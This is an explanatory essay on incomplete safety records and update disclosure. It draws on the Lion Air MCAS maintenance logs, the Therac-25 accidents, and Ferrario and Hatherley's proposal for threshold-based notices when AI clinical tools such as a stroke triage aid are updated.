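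On the Lion Air flight, the captain saw what happened but did not write it down. A complete entry might have read: "Stick shaker active from take-off to landing. Tail repeatedly trimmed nose down without command. Stopped with cutout switches, returned when they were reset. First flight since left angle-of-attack sensor replaced." The captain could have written this without diagnosing the fault or knowing that MCAS existed.

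Such an entry would have justified grounding the aircraft until engineers found the cause, because KNKT considers an aircraft with a continuously active stick shaker unfit to fly. The last sentence of the entry would also have given the engineer a strong clue, since new symptoms on the first flight after a repair suggest that the repair caused them. The log already contained the information in that sentence, but on another page.

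Lion Air changed its instructions within days, telling pilots to describe faults in as much detail as engineers needed, use the manufacturer's fault codes and keep in mind the next crew to fly the aircraft.

The Denpasar engineer's entry needed to include the three test readings. If the engineer had done the test and written them down, the error should have been obvious before the aircraft left. Without the test, a careful reader would have seen from the blank space that nobody had confirmed the repair. But requiring readings helps only if someone checks them, and KNKT found that neither the airline nor the maintenance company noticed that the readings were missing.

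### What accident reports can and cannot establish

KNKT could trace the lost information because several records of the same flight survived. The flight recorder showed when the stick shaker and the tail moved, and the investigators could compare this with the log entry, the captain's safety report and his own account. Together, these records are strong evidence of what the next crew could not have known. The record for the Therac-25 is less complete. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information is available about how AECL developed and managed the software.

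Even a thorough accident report cannot show how often log entries mislead people, because investigators write these reports about flights that went wrong. Suppose crews leave something important out of 5 per cent of all log entries. Even if these omissions had no effect on safety, about 5 per cent of accidents would still follow one. To find out whether omissions increase the risk of an accident, researchers would need to compare logs from accident flights with a sample from ordinary flights.

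A report also cannot establish what people would have done with better information. The crew that landed safely in Jakarta and the crew that crashed faced nearly the same failure, but what each knew was not the only difference between them. The first crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, and their captain had talked to the engineer before the flight. On the second flight, the first officer struggled to find the right checklist, as he had in training. KNKT names the incomplete log entry as a contributing factor, meaning that a complete one would have made the accident less likely or less severe. That judgement is well supported, but nobody can measure how much difference a complete entry would have made.

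### When software changes in service

A replacement sensor is supposed to work as the old one did, but new software may behave differently on purpose, so an operator has to learn what has changed as well as whether the fault is gone. According to Transportstyrelsen, an aircraft's modification records must identify any software that helps operate or control it, but need not cover navigation databases or entertainment systems. This requirement depends on the software's purpose, and a pilot cannot learn from an identification number how the new version behaves.

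Philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls a related problem *update opacity*. It occurs when expert users cannot explain why a system gives a different output from its previous version for the same input. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe several ways this can happen. The relevant information may not have been recorded, may not be accessible to users in time, or may be too technical for them to use.

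In their invented example, an AI system helps emergency doctors decide which stroke patients to transfer to a specialist hospital. After eight months, the developer retrains it because the hospitals' scanners have changed. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. The doctors learned when to trust its advice from experience that is now partly out of date. As with the update described earlier, which made an aid more accurate but changed where its errors occurred, an improved system can still mislead its users.

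### Which changes to disclose

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that developers should neither announce every change nor keep quiet about all of them. Their proposal starts with a *trustworthiness profile*, a list of measurements such as accuracy, stability and how well human oversight works. These measurements place the system in one of a few levels. If an update moves it to a different level, the developer may have to withdraw the update or have the system assessed again. If it stays at the same level, the developer compares its measurements with those at its launch and tells users about the update if

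Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at launch, m(tᵢ) is the set after update i, Δ measures the distance between them, and ε is the threshold for disclosure. The simplest Δ is the sum of the absolute differences.

The result depends on what the developer measures. Suppose the stroke system recommended transfer for 30 per cent of patients in every age group before an update. It now recommends transfer for 45 per cent of the 200 patients over 75 and about 26 per cent of the 800 younger ones. The total is still 300 transfers per 1,000 patients, so a profile with only the overall rate shows no change. If the profile lists the two age groups separately, the distance is about 0.19, which would trigger a notice at a threshold of 0.10.

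Whether an update triggers a notice also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Comparing each version only with the one before would let many small changes add up without a notice. Comparing every version with the original avoids this, but once the system has moved past the threshold, each later update triggers a notice even if it changes almost nothing. Comparing with the last version users were told about would avoid both problems, provided they had understood the notice.

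Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it worked automatically in the background and crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation. The US regulator agreed. KNKT found that their discussions had not considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. A profile based only on normal operation could lead to the same error, so it should also describe how the system behaves when one of its inputs is wrong.

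Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to be justified case by case, and they have not tested the proposal with users. The proposal's main practical strength is that developers would have to write down their reasons for not announcing a change. If a patient came to harm after an unannounced update, investigators could examine that decision.

### Whether people would read the notices

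The case for a threshold depends on the claim that too many notices overwhelm users. Ferrario and Hatherley give no figures for this, and the other evidence is indirect. Leveson and Turner quote a Therac-25 operator who had become insensitive to the machine's malfunction messages, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. These were error messages, though, and users may treat occasional update notices differently. Most of the Autopilot users in Dikmen's survey had read the release notes, but that update added a major new ability to their cars.

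If the claim is right, even an imperfect threshold can help. Suppose a hospital's software has 50 updates a year, three of which change its advice in important ways. If the developer announces all 50 and doctors read 20 per cent of the notices, a doctor will read 0.6 of the important ones on average. If the developer announces only five, including two of the three important ones, and doctors read 90 per cent, the average rises to 1.8. Announcing all 50 would be better if doctors read more than 60 per cent of them, so researchers need to measure how reading rates fall as notices become more frequent.

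Where a notice appears may matter as much as how many there are. For the stroke system, Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner on the screen where doctors make the decision, naming the patients affected, with a summary one tap away and a full record for auditors. They also want users or their organisations to acknowledge notices. An acknowledgement can prove that a notice arrived, but a doctor in a hurry can dismiss the notice unread. It would be better to ask doctors which patients the update affects, or to check whether they examine the system's advice for those patients more closely.
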